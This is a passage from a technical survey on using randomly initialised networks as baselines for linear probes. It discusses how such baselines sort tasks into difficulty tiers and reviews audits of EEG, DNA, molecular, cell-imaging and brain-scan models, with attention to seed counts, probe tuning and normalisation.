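Untrained transformers score highest, even though people usually regard them as having weaker built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. A linear probe on random weights measures how much of the input survives in a form the probe can use, which has little to do with how well a design learns from images. The students' scores are consistent with this, since VGG11 started five points behind ViT-Base but finished almost eight points ahead after copying a random teacher.

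### Gains from unrelated training

The students' results also complicate the idea that a gain measures what a network learned about a property. VGG11 gained 15.4 points at recognising ten kinds of object after training without labels, a trained teacher or altered copies of the images. The images still mattered, because Sarnthein and colleagues found that students trained on random inputs did much worse. The gain therefore includes any effect that fitting a network to images has on its features, even when the objective is to imitate an untrained teacher.

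Something similar seems to have happened with the particle detectors. Training the ResNet to count tracks in oxygen events raised its score on boron, another track-counting task, from 0.521 to 0.627. Training it to tell protons from alpha particles, in a different detector, raised the score to 0.643. These two scores differ by less than the variation across runs, so training on track counting had no visible advantage over training on an unrelated task. The oxygen task shows the same pattern, with 0.701 after related training and 0.696 after unrelated training.

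One explanation is that both kinds of training repair some of the scrambling done by random convolutional layers, which would make many properties easier to read. Training must also have an effect that depends on the training data, because on magnesium-21 the ResNet scored 0.951 after training on magnesium-20 and only 0.879 after training on oxygen. Comparing gains from related and unrelated training can separate the two effects, and it needs only one more set of trained weights.

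### How similar untrained networks are

Probe scores measure how much information a probe can read from a network, but not whether two networks arrange the data in the same way. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, measured this similarity while developing a method for choosing which pretrained models to combine. For each item in a test set, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in each of two networks and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. Two unrelated arrangements of a thousand items would share about 1% of these neighbours.

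| Networks compared | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, different random weights | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Different families, random weights | about 0.54 | about 0.35 |
| Trained against random weights | 0.09 to 0.28 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Two random initializations of the same image network produce largely the same pattern of similarities between images. This supports treating an untrained score as a property of the design and suggests that a few seeds are often enough for image models. Language models vary more between seeds and probably need more of them. The similarity patterns match less well across architecture families, which is consistent with the ResNet and PointNet giving different difficulty tiers.

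Training leaves very little of the original arrangement. On average, a trained image model shares 19% of its neighbours with a random one. Subtracting an untrained score is easiest to justify when training adds to what was already there, but this low overlap suggests that training replaces it instead. Conditional probing, which gives the probe both the trained and untrained features, would show how much of their information is the same.

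The architecture still affects the trained model. Families whose random-weight versions agree more also tend to agree more after pretraining, with a correlation of 0.69 over 21 pairs of image families and 0.91 over 42 pairs of language families. The pairs share members, so there are fewer independent observations than pairs. A gain from training therefore partly reflects the architecture. However, random-weight agreement had little relation to how well an image model and a language model could later be aligned, with a rank correlation of only 0.11.

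### Transformers and state-space models

Randomising the weights can reverse a comparison between families. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 language models. Six were transformers, in which every token can draw directly on all earlier tokens. Nine were state-space models or close relatives, such as Mamba, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size running state. The other six were hybrids.

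Hoang and colleagues measured how varied the token vectors of a text are at the output layer. Let $\sigma_k$ be the singular values of the matrix of token vectors, which give its strength in each independent direction, and let $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$. The effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right),$$

which is roughly the number of directions that the vectors make real use of. Dividing by the largest possible value puts it between 0 and 1. They then drew new weights for most of each network, using three standard recipes:

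| Family average | Trained | Gaussian | Xavier | Kaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.416 | 0.233 | 0.073 | 0.100 |
| State-space models | 0.274 | 0.705 | 0.654 | 0.663 |
| Hybrids | 0.281 | 0.689 | 0.633 | 0.627 |

Transformers have the most varied outputs among the trained models, but by far the least varied with random weights. This comparison shows that the narrower outputs of trained models with a running state come from training. The trained models alone might suggest that a running state forces the output to become uniform.

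The result for a single model can depend heavily on how the untrained twin's weights are drawn. Qwen2.5-32B, a transformer, has an effective rank of 0.372 when trained. Its untrained twin has 0.554 with Gaussian weights and 0.009 with Xavier weights, so training lowers the rank relative to the Gaussian twin but raises it about forty-fold relative to the Xavier one.

These random networks keep some learned parts, including the normalisation settings and, in the state-space models, the rates of forgetting, so they aren't full untrained twins. The transformers also kept their token embeddings throughout, while the other models lost theirs under two of the recipes. Hoang and colleagues checked the effect of this difference on one transformer, Pythia-1.4B, and one state-space model, Mamba-1.4B. On a retrieval task with Gaussian weights, Mamba's lead was 0.365 when both kept their embeddings, 0.493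 when neither did, and 0.517 when only Pythia did, as in the main comparison. Mamba also led when the networks were freshly built with 24 layers, scoring 0.91 against 0.16 to 0.27 for a transformer.

Hoang and colleagues used probes to find where in a long prompt the answer to a question was located, but they report scores only for trained models. In the best layer, transformers averaged 94.2% and state-space models 65.0% on a task with 11 possible positions. A control with shuffled labels stayed near the chance level of 9.1%, which rules out a leak in the procedure but doesn't show how much of the transformers' 29-point lead existed before training.

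Effective rank is a poor guide to what a probe can read, so it can't fill the gap. At the output layer on this task, Mamba2 and a hybrid version of it keep similar shares of their peak effective rank (10.0% and 11.7%), but their probe scores are 55.1% and 90.8%. A probe for 11 positions needs at most ten directions, so a network can lose most of its effective rank and a probe can still read the answer.

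### When "untrained" means trained from scratch

Some papers use "untrained" in a different sense. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which compares five architectures, the rows labelled "untrained" are for networks that start from random weights and then train on the target tasks. These rows therefore don't provide the untrained baselines needed to sort tasks into tiers.

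Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a network instead of using its frozen states. They use small artificial datasets in which all inputs with the same underlying state have the same label. In Othello, for example, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board share a label. After fine-tuning on many such datasets, they check how often the network gives the same prediction for new inputs that share a state and different predictions for inputs that don't.

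On Othello, the "untrained" transformer scores 0.708 for treating equal boards alike and 0.843 for telling different boards apart. The version pretrained on game records scores 0.703 and 0.624. These scores compare learning new tasks about the board from random weights and from pretrained weights, and they suggest that pretraining on Othello games gave the transformer no advantage. They don't show that a transformer with frozen random weights represents the board better than a trained one, or measure how easily a probe could read the board from an untrained network.

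Before using a published "untrained" score to set tiers, it is therefore worth checking that nobody updated the network's weights after the random draw.

### Should a good starting point count?

After pretraining on magnesium data, PointNet scores 0.889 on counting tracks in boron data, compared with 0.872 for the untrained network. If we ignored the untrained score when asking what the network learned, we would credit training with performance that comes from the architecture.

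If the laboratory has to sort next month's boron events, it should use PointNet, even though the network had most of its accuracy before training. People chose the design because it suits clouds of points, so that early accuracy is an advantage. Ranking the networks by their gain from training would put the ResNet first, although it is worse on every task.

Ranking architectures by gain can favor a bad design. The small ResNet56 gained 13.9 points from copying its random teacher, while ViT-Base gained 2.7. But ResNet56 still ended up at 27.9%, well below raw pixels, because its untrained layers had destroyed so much of the information in the input.

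However, a high untrained score is weak evidence of a good inductive bias. Inductive bias usually means the tendency to pick some solutions over others when learning from limited data, and a frozen random network isn't learning. VGG11 and ViT-Base show how much untrained scores and inductive bias can diverge. Training a network from scratch on a small dataset, as Vafa and colleagues do, comes closer to measuring what its architecture contributes to learning.

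A network's starting weights also contribute to that bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in very few steps. One of the tasks was to infer a rule, such as "red and striped", from ten labelled pictures. After 200 training steps from ordinary random weights, four architectures scored between 77.5% and 84.2%. After a single step from meta-learned weights, the same four architectures scored between 93.5% and 94.6%, so most of the difference between them had gone.

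That result means an untrained score reflects both the architecture and the method used to set its starting weights, as the Qwen figures also show. Architecture still matters, though. On modular arithmetic with 20 examples and numbers shown as images, the error after meta-learning ranged from 0.12 for an LSTM to 0.88 for a transformer. Bencomo and colleagues also found that architectures that did well from random weights tended to benefit more from meta-learning.

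The trained score seems the right basis for choosing which network to use, and the gain over the untrained twin for claims about what training changed. Measuring PointNet and the ResNet against their untrained twins compares their learning more fairly but their designs less fairly.

### Differences that the twin leaves in place

A wide network has an advantage because it gives the probe more features. Subtracting the untrained twin's score removes much of this advantage, since the twin is just as wide. The subtraction can't remove the effect of size on how much a network learns, and it doesn't control for differences in training data or training budget, because the twin wasn't trained.

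The particle-detector comparison uses the same training data and a width of 512 features for both networks, but the networks differ about 250-fold in size. Their training also differed, which may explain some of the difference in gains. The researchers randomly shifted event coordinates while training the ResNet but not PointNet, and on magnesium they started PointNet's training with a learning rate a hundred times lower. The lower learning rate could shrink PointNet's gain, and the random shifts could help or hurt the ResNet depending on whether position matters for the task.

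Language models allow a closer match. Hoang and colleagues include four models with 2.7 or 2.8 billion weights, all trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. On the 11-position task, the best layer scored 99.8% for the transformer Pythia, 70.7% for Mamba, 79.8% for Mamba2 and 99.9% for a Mamba2 hybrid. The hybrid has attention in only six of its 64 blocks, so a small design change accounts for about 20 points. Even Mamba2 and its hybrid lack untrained probe scores, which would show whether attention makes the position readable before training or only helps the network learn it.

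Most comparisons are less tidy. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) fitted the same kind of linear probe to 40 pretrained DNA models on 100 tasks. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.57, but in 25 cases a model at least five times smaller beat a larger one. To isolate architecture, *GENEB* matched models by the broad type of training data and by how they split up DNA sequences, which left only one state-space model, eccDNAMamba. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.419, against 0.550 for GenomeOcean-500M, a transformer of similar size. One model is too few to judge a whole family, and the two models' training data could still be very different even though both sets are classed as "multiple species".

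The order flipped on chromatin accessibility (which stretches of DNA are open to proteins), where eccDNAMamba scored 0.599 and GenomeOcean 0.475. Ledneva and colleagues suggest that the task may suit the inductive biases of state-space models, in combination with varied training data. Probing untrained copies of both models would be a good first test because it takes little compute. If the untrained state-space model also led on chromatin accessibility, the advantage would probably come from how the design passes information along. If it didn't, the design might still help the model learn, or the advantage might come from the training data. Distinguishing between those two explanations would require training both architectures on the same DNA.

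## Audits of pretrained scientific models with untrained controls

Several recent audits of scientific models include untrained copies of the models, which the DNA comparison lacked. The audits don't grade tasks by how well the untrained copies score, but they report enough results to show how real benchmark tasks would be graded.

### Six networks for brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* tests five public networks pretrained on large collections of EEG recordings, plus an in-house one. It fits the same kind of logistic-regression probe to each network and to a randomly initialised version of it. The study also fits this kind of probe to band power, a classical EEG feature that measures the signal's strength in five frequency ranges at each electrode and makes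 a natural input floor.

Four of the tasks come from outside the hospital archive that most of the networks had seen in pretraining. The probe has to detect the P300 (a brief response to a noticed event), identify one of five sleep stages or eight emotions, or tell which of four movements a person is imagining. Each cell gives the pretrained score, then the random one:

| Network | P300 (AUROC) | Sleep stage (balanced accuracy) | Emotion (macro-F1) | Imagined movement (accuracy) |
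|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.768 / 0.703 | 0.596 / 0.461 | 0.165 / 0.139 | 0.344 / 0.288 |
| LaBraM | 0.742 / 0.684 | 0.527 / 0.479 | 0.168 / 0.136 | 0.354 / 0.301 |
| EEGPT | 0.588 / 0.641 | 0.552 / 0.584 | 0.151 / 0.154 | 0.278 / 0.379 |
| LUNA | 0.615 / 0.568 | 0.568 / 0.593 | 0.165 / 0.174 | 0.316 / 0.344 |
| LuMamba | 0.628 / 0.581 | 0.565 / 0.601 | 0.162 / 0.167 | |
| In-house | 0.795 / 0.763 | 0.366 / 0.360 | 0.147 / 0.142 | 0.370 / 0.365 |
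| Band power | about 0.59 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.18–0.19 | about 0.515 |
| Chance | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

A randomly initialized copy beats the pretrained network for three of six networks on sleep, three of six on emotion, and two of five on imagined movement. Band power beats every network, pretrained or untrained, on emotion and imagined movement.

The untrained models' average scores, corrected for chance, are 0.31 for the P300, 0.39 for sleep, 0.03 for emotion and 0.11 for imagined movement. With cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, the first two tasks are medium and the other two are hard. The average gains from pretraining are small in both tiers, at 0.033 and 0.016 for the medium tasks and 0.008 and −0.003 for the hard ones. The largest single gain is CBraMod's 0.135 on sleep, but that raises its score to only 0.596, just below that of an untrained LuMamba.

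Training the probe on fewer labels did little to help the pretrained networks against random ones here, unlike in Zhang and Bowman's tagging experiments. In a separate test on three other benchmarks, the study cut the probe's training data to a tenth of its size. The gap between pretrained and random networks moved in favour of pretraining by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 cases, and in three of those the pretrained network still did worse than the random one.

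The in-house network's scores reflect a coding error. Its first layer should pass frequencies from 2 to 100 Hz, but it passes almost nothing above 1 Hz. Its randomly initialized version is the best of the six on the P300, a slow signal, and the worst on sleep, where faster rhythms matter. An untrained score can therefore depend on a bug in the architecture's code as well as on its intended design. Removing this network would not change the difficulty tiers.

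### Choosing the layer on test data

Researchers can probe any layer, so they have to choose which layer's score to report. Picking the layer with the highest test score uses the test data both to choose the layer and to evaluate it. The EEG study instead chooses the layer on separate validation data, then scores it once on the test set.

It also finds that choosing on test data instead of validation data raises the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, across 36 combinations of network, benchmark and initialisation. In nine of the 36, a middle layer looks better than the output layer when test scores are used to choose, but worse when validation scores are used.

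Subtracting the untrained score doesn't fully cancel the inflation on the benchmark for detecting Alzheimer's disease, which has only four people in its test set. Choosing on test data adds an average of 0.101 to the pretrained scores and 0.049 to the untrained ones, so it inflates the average gain by about 0.05.

For LaBraM it changes the sign of the gain. The layer with the best test score reaches 0.989, against 0.857 for the random twin, which looks like a gain of 0.132. The layer chosen on validation data scores only 0.808, while the twin's score stays the same, so the gain is −0.049. (A second random twin scored 0.741, which would make the gain positive again.)

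Choosing the layer by its test score could also distort comparisons between architectures, since a 24-layer network has more chances of a lucky score than a four-layer network.

### Small gains with different causes

A gain near zero can mean that the input already makes the task easy, that the task is hard for every model tested, or that pretraining didn't help even though there was room to improve. The table below compares two of the EEG tasks, averaged over networks, with two properties from A S and colleagues' study of a molecule-design network. The simple inputs in that study are standard chemical descriptors and fingerprints.

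| Task | Untrained | Trained | Simple inputs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular size (R²) | about 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Emotion (macro-F1) | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.177–0.190 | unknown |
| Imagined movement (accuracy) | 0.335 | 0.332 | 0.514–0.516 | at least 0.55 |
| Drug-likeness (R²) | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.61 | 1 |

Molecular size is easy to predict from the input because it is a rescaled molecular weight, which is the sum of the weights of the atoms the network receives. The untrained score is so close to 1 that training could not have produced a visible gain.

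Emotion is a hard task, and no method in the study scores far above chance on it. There is some signal, because band power beats all 500 probes fitted to shuffled labels, whose scores average about 0.12. The probe uses only the middle five seconds of each labelled stretch. Those seconds may contain little about emotion, or every method tested may miss what is there.

Imagined movement looks almost as hard when measured with the networks, but EEGNet, a small convolutional network trained from scratch on the same recordings, reaches an accuracy of 0.552. The recordings clearly contain the information, but both the random and the pretrained encoders make most of it hard to extract with a linear probe. The probe's linearity doesn't seem to be the cause, since an MLP did no better on the pretrained networks' output layers in two related movement benchmarks. The task's corrected score is 0.35 when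 measured with band power, which moves it from hard to medium.

Drug-likeness is the clearest case where training could have improved the score but barely did. A fixed formula computes it from the molecule, so the maximum score is 1, and training closed about 1% of the gap between the untrained score and that maximum. Of the eleven properties that A S and colleagues probed, flexibility, which counts rotatable bonds, gained the most from training, but only 0.036. The chemical descriptors scored about 0.2 higher than the trained network on flexibility, so that score could also have improved further.

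The drug-likeness result seems odd because training rewarded the network for designing drug-like molecules. The network learned to do that, which an untrained network can't do, but this kind of probe is "insensitive to what training accomplished", as A S and colleagues put it. They used only one random initialisation, though a gain of 0.005 is unlikely to become important with more.

So "pretraining didn't help" should mean only that pretraining didn't make the property easier for the probe to read. In the EEG study, pretraining affected frozen and fine-tuned scores very differently. On a benchmark with two imagined movements, CBraMod's frozen features scored within 0.02 of its randomly initialized twin's, but with all the weights fine-tuned, the pretrained version scored 0.237 higher. On the Alzheimer's benchmark, pretraining slightly improved LUNA's frozen score but lowered its fine-tuned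 score by 0.290.

In these runs, the random networks had a learning rate ten times that of the pretrained ones, but LUNA's loss persisted when the rates were equal. These two cases are extremes. Only 5 of the 30 network-benchmark pairings had a fine-tuning gain of more than twice its standard deviation across runs.

### Undetectable, easy and learned

One set of microscopy tasks includes easy, learnable and possibly impossible cases. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, compared pretrained image networks with untrained ones on pictures of human cells treated with eight reference compounds. Without fitting a probe, they used each treated sample as a query, ranked other samples by how similar their representations were to the query's, and checked how highly samples with the same compound ranked.

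Every network performed close to chance on at least two of the compounds. Another compound was about as easy for untrained networks as for pretrained ones, and only pretrained networks could reliably retrieve a fourth. Sorting by untrained scores would separate the easy compound from the rest, but it would probably put the fourth in the same hard tier as the two near-chance compounds, even though training matters most for the fourth.

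Svatko and colleagues suggest that the two undetected compounds have little or no visible effect on the cells. That may be right, but they chose the eight compounds partly because their effects are reproducible. The images could also contain a signal that no current network captures.

A benchmark can even look exhausted when models could still do better on it. In another of their tests, each cell has one of 736 genes switched off, and a good network should give similar representations to genes that work together. The score is the share of known gene pairs that fall within the 5% of pairs the network rates most similar, so chance is 0.05. Untrained vision transformers (ViTs) did about as well as pretrained ones, and a single random convolutional layer was competitive with the best of them. The pretrained and untrained ViTs also ranked the gene pairs similarly, which suggests they relied on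 the same information.

Someone who stopped there might conclude that the images had nothing more to offer. But two private networks, trained on large collections of the same type of image, found about 1.5 times as many known pairs as the other models. The public networks had room to improve, and their pretraining hadn't used it. (One of the paper's authors works for the company behind the private networks, and nobody outside can probe their layers.)

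Svatko and colleagues also varied the design of the untrained ViTs. Changing the network's size, the layer, the method of pooling or the size of the image patches barely affected the average score:

| What varied | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
| Network size (small to huge) | 0.19–0.20 |
| Depth of the layer | 0.19–0.20 |
| Pooling method | 0.19–0.20 |
| Patch size (2 to 32 pixels) | 0.17–0.20 |

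This is reassuring if the reference model is a ViT, but it doesn't extend to other model families. On CORUM, a database of protein complexes, untrained small ViTs found 29% to 34% of the known pairs, while untrained ResNet50s found 12% to 14%. After correcting for chance, the task is of medium difficulty for the ViT and hard for the ResNet.

The average also combines very different tasks. On Reactome, a database of biological pathways, the same small ViTs found only 5% to 6% of the pairs, which is essentially chance level. Grading each database separately would show this, whereas the average of 0.20 doesn't represent the result on any of them.

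### Adding a ceiling and a floor

These examples suggest reporting each tier label with the untrained score, the score of a simple input baseline and the best available estimate of the ceiling. A tissue benchmark from the same paper shows why the simple baseline is needed. The task is to predict the activity of 50 genes from a stained image of a tumour, and the score is the average correlation between predicted and measured activity. Svatko and colleagues also tried predicting gene activity from only the number of cells in the image.

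| Tumour | Best untrained network | Cell count | Best tissue-trained network | Gain over untrained | Gain over cell count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Prostate | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Skin | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Colon | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Training seems to have helped equally with kidney and prostate tumours when the untrained networks are the baseline, but it added more than twice as much for kidney tumours when the baseline is the cell count. Half of the apparent learning on the prostate images could just be better cell counting.

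The figures are rough because each entry is the best of several models or settings, and the untrained kidney score varies by 0.14 between test folds. The cell-count baseline is also less simple than it sounds, because counting the cells required a trained segmentation network.

The table doesn't show why the gain on colon tumours is small. Measurements of gene activity are noisy, and 0.38 might be close to the best possible score or well below it. Svatko and colleagues recommend estimating such limits from biological replicates, since a model is unlikely to predict an experiment better than a repeat of that experiment does.

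Simple baselines can also differ widely. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* tests several on the CHB-MIT dataset, where the probe must distinguish seizures from other brain activity in children with epilepsy. The paper's main network is REVE, which has 69 million weights.

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random projection of the raw signal | 0.505 |
| Untrained REVE | 0.691 |
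| Simple handcrafted features | 0.700 |
| Richer handcrafted features with boosted trees | 0.739 |
| Pretrained REVE | 0.793 |

The random projection scores at chance on this task, while untrained REVE's score places the task in the medium tier. This is probably because the wave's peaks fall at different times in different samples, so a linear projection can't measure the wave's strength, but a network with nonlinear layers can, even with random weights. The projection is therefore a poor floor for this task, and the handcrafted features are a much better one.

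Pretrained REVE scores well above its untrained version, but it beats the best handcrafted result by only 0.054, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.112. The handcrafted result may itself be too low, because the researchers rescaled every four-second segment to the same amplitude. This removed a useful cue, since seizures can produce unusually large waves.

A large gain can also come from a weak starting point. Pretraining raised REVE's score by 0.193, from 0.574 to 0.767, on the task of distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia. Simple handcrafted features scored 0.671, so about half of that gain only brought REVE up to their level.

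In distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, a network called BIOT scored an AUROC of 0.836 after pretraining and 0.835 before, and richer handcrafted features also scored 0.835. The task would be graded easy, at 0.67 after correction. But an AUROC of 0.84 is far from perfect, and without knowing the highest achievable score, we can't tell whether the three methods have found all the available information or are all missing the same part of it.

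The protocol also advises against comparing AUROCs across tasks, because the patients, outcomes and units of analysis differ. This is a serious objection to tiers, which depend on comparing untrained scores across tasks. On the Alzheimer's task, simple handcrafted features scored 0.806 on four-second segments and 0.878 when the researchers combined each person's segments into one prediction. An untrained network's score could change in the same way and move the task to another tier. Comparing architectures within a task avoids the problem, but tasks in the same tier need to share at least the same unit of analysis.

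### A sixfold difference from training

Untrained networks sometimes perform far worse than trained ones. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict the brain activity of people learning simple video games in an MRI scanner. They gave each model a text description of what the player saw, took the hidden state at the last token of the input, and fitted a linear model to predict the scanner's measurements from it. Trained Qwen 3.5 models did 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as random networks with the same architecture.

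The absolute scores are low. The strongest models' predictions correlated at about 0.07 to 0.10 with activity in visual areas, which implies roughly 0.01 to 0.02 for random networks. That untrained score puts the task firmly in the hard tier. The raw gain is less than 0.1, so the result looks less impressive as a gain than as a ratio, because ratios become very large when the untrained score is close to zero.

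How good a correlation of 0.10 is depends on the highest correlation achievable given the noise in the scanner measurements. Researchers often estimate this noise by showing people the same thing twice, but Botos and colleagues couldn't easily do this because every game unfolded differently. The best models would be about halfway to the maximum if it were 0.2, but only about a tenth of the way if it were 1.

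The difference between trained and random models still looks real. Shuffling the order of the hidden states within a game episode lowered the scores substantially, so the scores don't just reflect which game is on the screen. Training alone isn't enough to produce high scores, since two networks trained to play the games scored below 0.015 in visual areas, about the same as the random language models.

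Two choices in the method may have kept the random networks' scores low. The linear model also received the player's button presses, the game and level, and the time, so a network's score reflected only what it added to these inputs. This is similar to conditional probing and removes some of the easy information that random networks tend to preserve. The trained models kept their advantage when Botos and colleagues left these inputs out. Reading only the last token may also put a random network at a disadvantage, because its untrained attention layers have to carry all the information there from earlier in the text.

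### What the audits can't separate

The six EEG networks differed in training objective, training data and how they handled electrodes, and comparing them with their untrained versions can't separate the effects of these differences. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* therefore treats any link between their design and their scores as a hypothesis. For example, CBraMod's large gain on sleep could come from its separate attention to time and electrodes, its training recordings, or both.

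An untrained twin doesn't control for unsuitable input. CBraMod was pretrained on 30-second windows, but the EEG study gave it five-second ones. Pretrained weights, unlike random ones, may depend on the format of their training data. A mismatch can therefore lower the trained model's score much more than the untrained one's and make pretraining look useless or harmful.

The scale of the input signals might explain why pretrained REVE did worse than its untrained version on CAUEEG, a set of 1,187 recordings from a Korean hospital. In the clinical protocol, pretrained REVE scored 0.570 at distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, while the untrained version scored 0.667 and simple features scored 0.734. The protocol compares the two versions on three tasks, and CAUEEG is the only one where the researchers didn't rescale the signals to a standard size. The network received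 them in volts, as values around 0.00001. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but rerunning both versions on rescaled signals would.

Pretraining data can also overlap with the test data. BIOT has the highest score on CHB-MIT, 0.875, but its pretraining included recordings from that dataset. Subtracting an untrained model's score would not remove the benefit of that exposure. Under the protocol, pretraining therefore gets credit only if a network beats the best handcrafted features by a statistically clear margin, has no known overlap with the test data, and beats both an untrained version of itself and a shuffled-label control. No task in the study met all of these conditions. The conditions were chosen after the analyses, so they are better treated as a proposal for future studies than as a test that these networks failed.

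None of these audits pretrains two architectures on the same data with the same objective and input format, because they mostly start from networks that other groups trained.

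## How the choice of baseline changes the tiers

Researchers who use networks trained by other groups can't change the training, but they choose every part of the untrained baseline: how many random copies to draw, which weights to randomise, how to fit the probe and how to turn its predictions into a score. Each choice can move a task across the tier cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, and some change the score by more than training does.

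### How many random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs that a dead salmon was responding to photographs of people. To catch similar false alarms in AI, the paper compares a trained network with many random ones. If $T$ is the trained score and $T_1, \ldots, T_B$ are the scores of $B$ copies with new random weights, the p-value is

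$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.0099 with 100 copies and 0.048 with 20. The particle-detector study used five copies of each network, so its p-values could not fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the gain.

The paper applied the test to BERT with 100 re-initialised copies. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the random copies. On part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is available in the word embeddings and survives the random layers.

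Testing every layer also raises the number of random copies needed. Dividing the 5% threshold by BERT's twelve layers gives 0.0042, and a test needs at least 239 copies to reach a p-value that low. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random copy requires only one test, so it needs fewer copies.

Placing a task in a tier requires only a good estimate of the average untrained score, which takes fewer copies. On the EEG benchmarks, the scores of two random draws of the same network differed by 0.030 on average. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.027, or 0.053 after correcting for chance on a balanced binary task. The 95% margin on the corrected score is then about 0.10 with one copy, 0.05 with five and 0.02 with 20. A task that scores 0.55 with a single copy could well belong in either the easy or medium tier.

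Some architectures need more untrained copies than others to give a stable baseline. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares image networks with brain recordings, used four random seeds for each of four architectures. Results were stable across seeds for the untrained vision transformer but varied more for the untrained ResNet and VGG networks.

Running extra random copies takes little compute compared with training. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, a medium-sized DINOv3 image network processed about 1,100 images per second on one H100 graphics processor. At that speed, running 20,000 images through 100 random copies would take about half an hour, plus the time to fit the probes.

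### Which weights to randomise

In another test, *The Dead Salmons* randomised only part of the network. It probed the small language model Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The 100 random copies kept the trained word embeddings but had new random weights in the transformer blocks.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained model's final layers scored higher by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. Compared with random guessing, the trained model's whole score looks like knowledge of geography that it has worked out. Using these partly random copies as the baseline instead attributes only the part above 0.38 to the trained blocks.

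Both scores put the task in the medium tier, but Garg's spelling-only baseline for world place names scored 0.61, which would put it in the easy tier. The paper doesn't report a score for a copy whose embeddings are also random, so the fully untrained score is unknown.

Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers helps show where in a network a gain arises. But it is a poor way to set tiers for several architectures, because trained embeddings reflect each model's training data. A task could look easier for one architecture only because its embeddings were trained on more text. Randomising everything avoids this problem but hides whether the gain comes from the embeddings or the later layers.

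*The Dead Salmons* lists other ways to build a comparison network, such as using a partly trained checkpoint or randomly rotating the trained representation. Random rotation is no use for grading linear probe tasks, because the baseline score would equal the trained score on every task. If a rotation $Q$ turns $h$ into $Qh$, the probe $WQ^{\top}$ makes the same predictions on the rotated representation as $W$ makes on the original, and its weights have the same L2 norm.

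### Tuning the probe

Tuning the probe's penalty, which moved the DINOv3 task from medium to easy, also cut its gain from 0.55 to 0.25.

A small calculation shows why the untrained score suffers more from a fixed penalty. Suppose one feature predicts the target perfectly. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, multiplies the correct weight by

$$k = \frac{ns^2}{ns^2 + \alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $s^2$ is the feature's variance and $\alpha$ is the penalty. The resulting R² is $1 - (1-k)^2$. If $ns^2$ is 20 times $\alpha$, then $k$ is 0.95 and R² is 0.998. If the same feature has a twentieth of the variance, which is roughly the difference between the random and trained networks in this study, $k$ falls to 0.5 and R² to 0.75, though the feature contains exactly the same information.

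Tuning takes more computation because trying nine penalties with five-fold cross-validation adds 45 fits per probe. Ridge regression can reuse most of the work across penalties, but logistic regression and MLP probes mostly can't.

The tiers also depend on what the probe reads from the network. The twelve targets were the horizontal and depth positions of six people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. With the fixed penalty, the untrained scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.61 when the probe read the network's summary vector. When it read the average over all image patches instead, four of the twelve positions moved to a harder tier. Svatko and colleagues found that pooling made little difference for untrained transformers on cell images, so this effect depends on the task.

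### Normalisation inside an untrained network

Many convolutional networks, including ResNets, use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using a mean and variance estimated during training. An untrained network has no such estimates, so the software uses a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which leaves the signal unchanged. Most transformers instead use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and variance afresh for each input. An untrained ResNet therefore lacks the normalisation that an untrained transformer still has.

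With tuned penalties, the probes in the computer-drawn scenes had these average scores:

| Network | Untrained R² | Trained R² | Tier with this network as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.45 | 0.86 | Medium |
| DINOv3, base | 0.66 | 0.91 | Easy |
| DINOv3, large | 0.74 | 0.91 | Easy |
| DINOv2, base | 0.58 | 0.91 | Medium |
| DeiT, base | 0.55 | 0.89 | Medium |
| CLIP, base | 0.45 | 0.87 | Medium |
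| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Easy |

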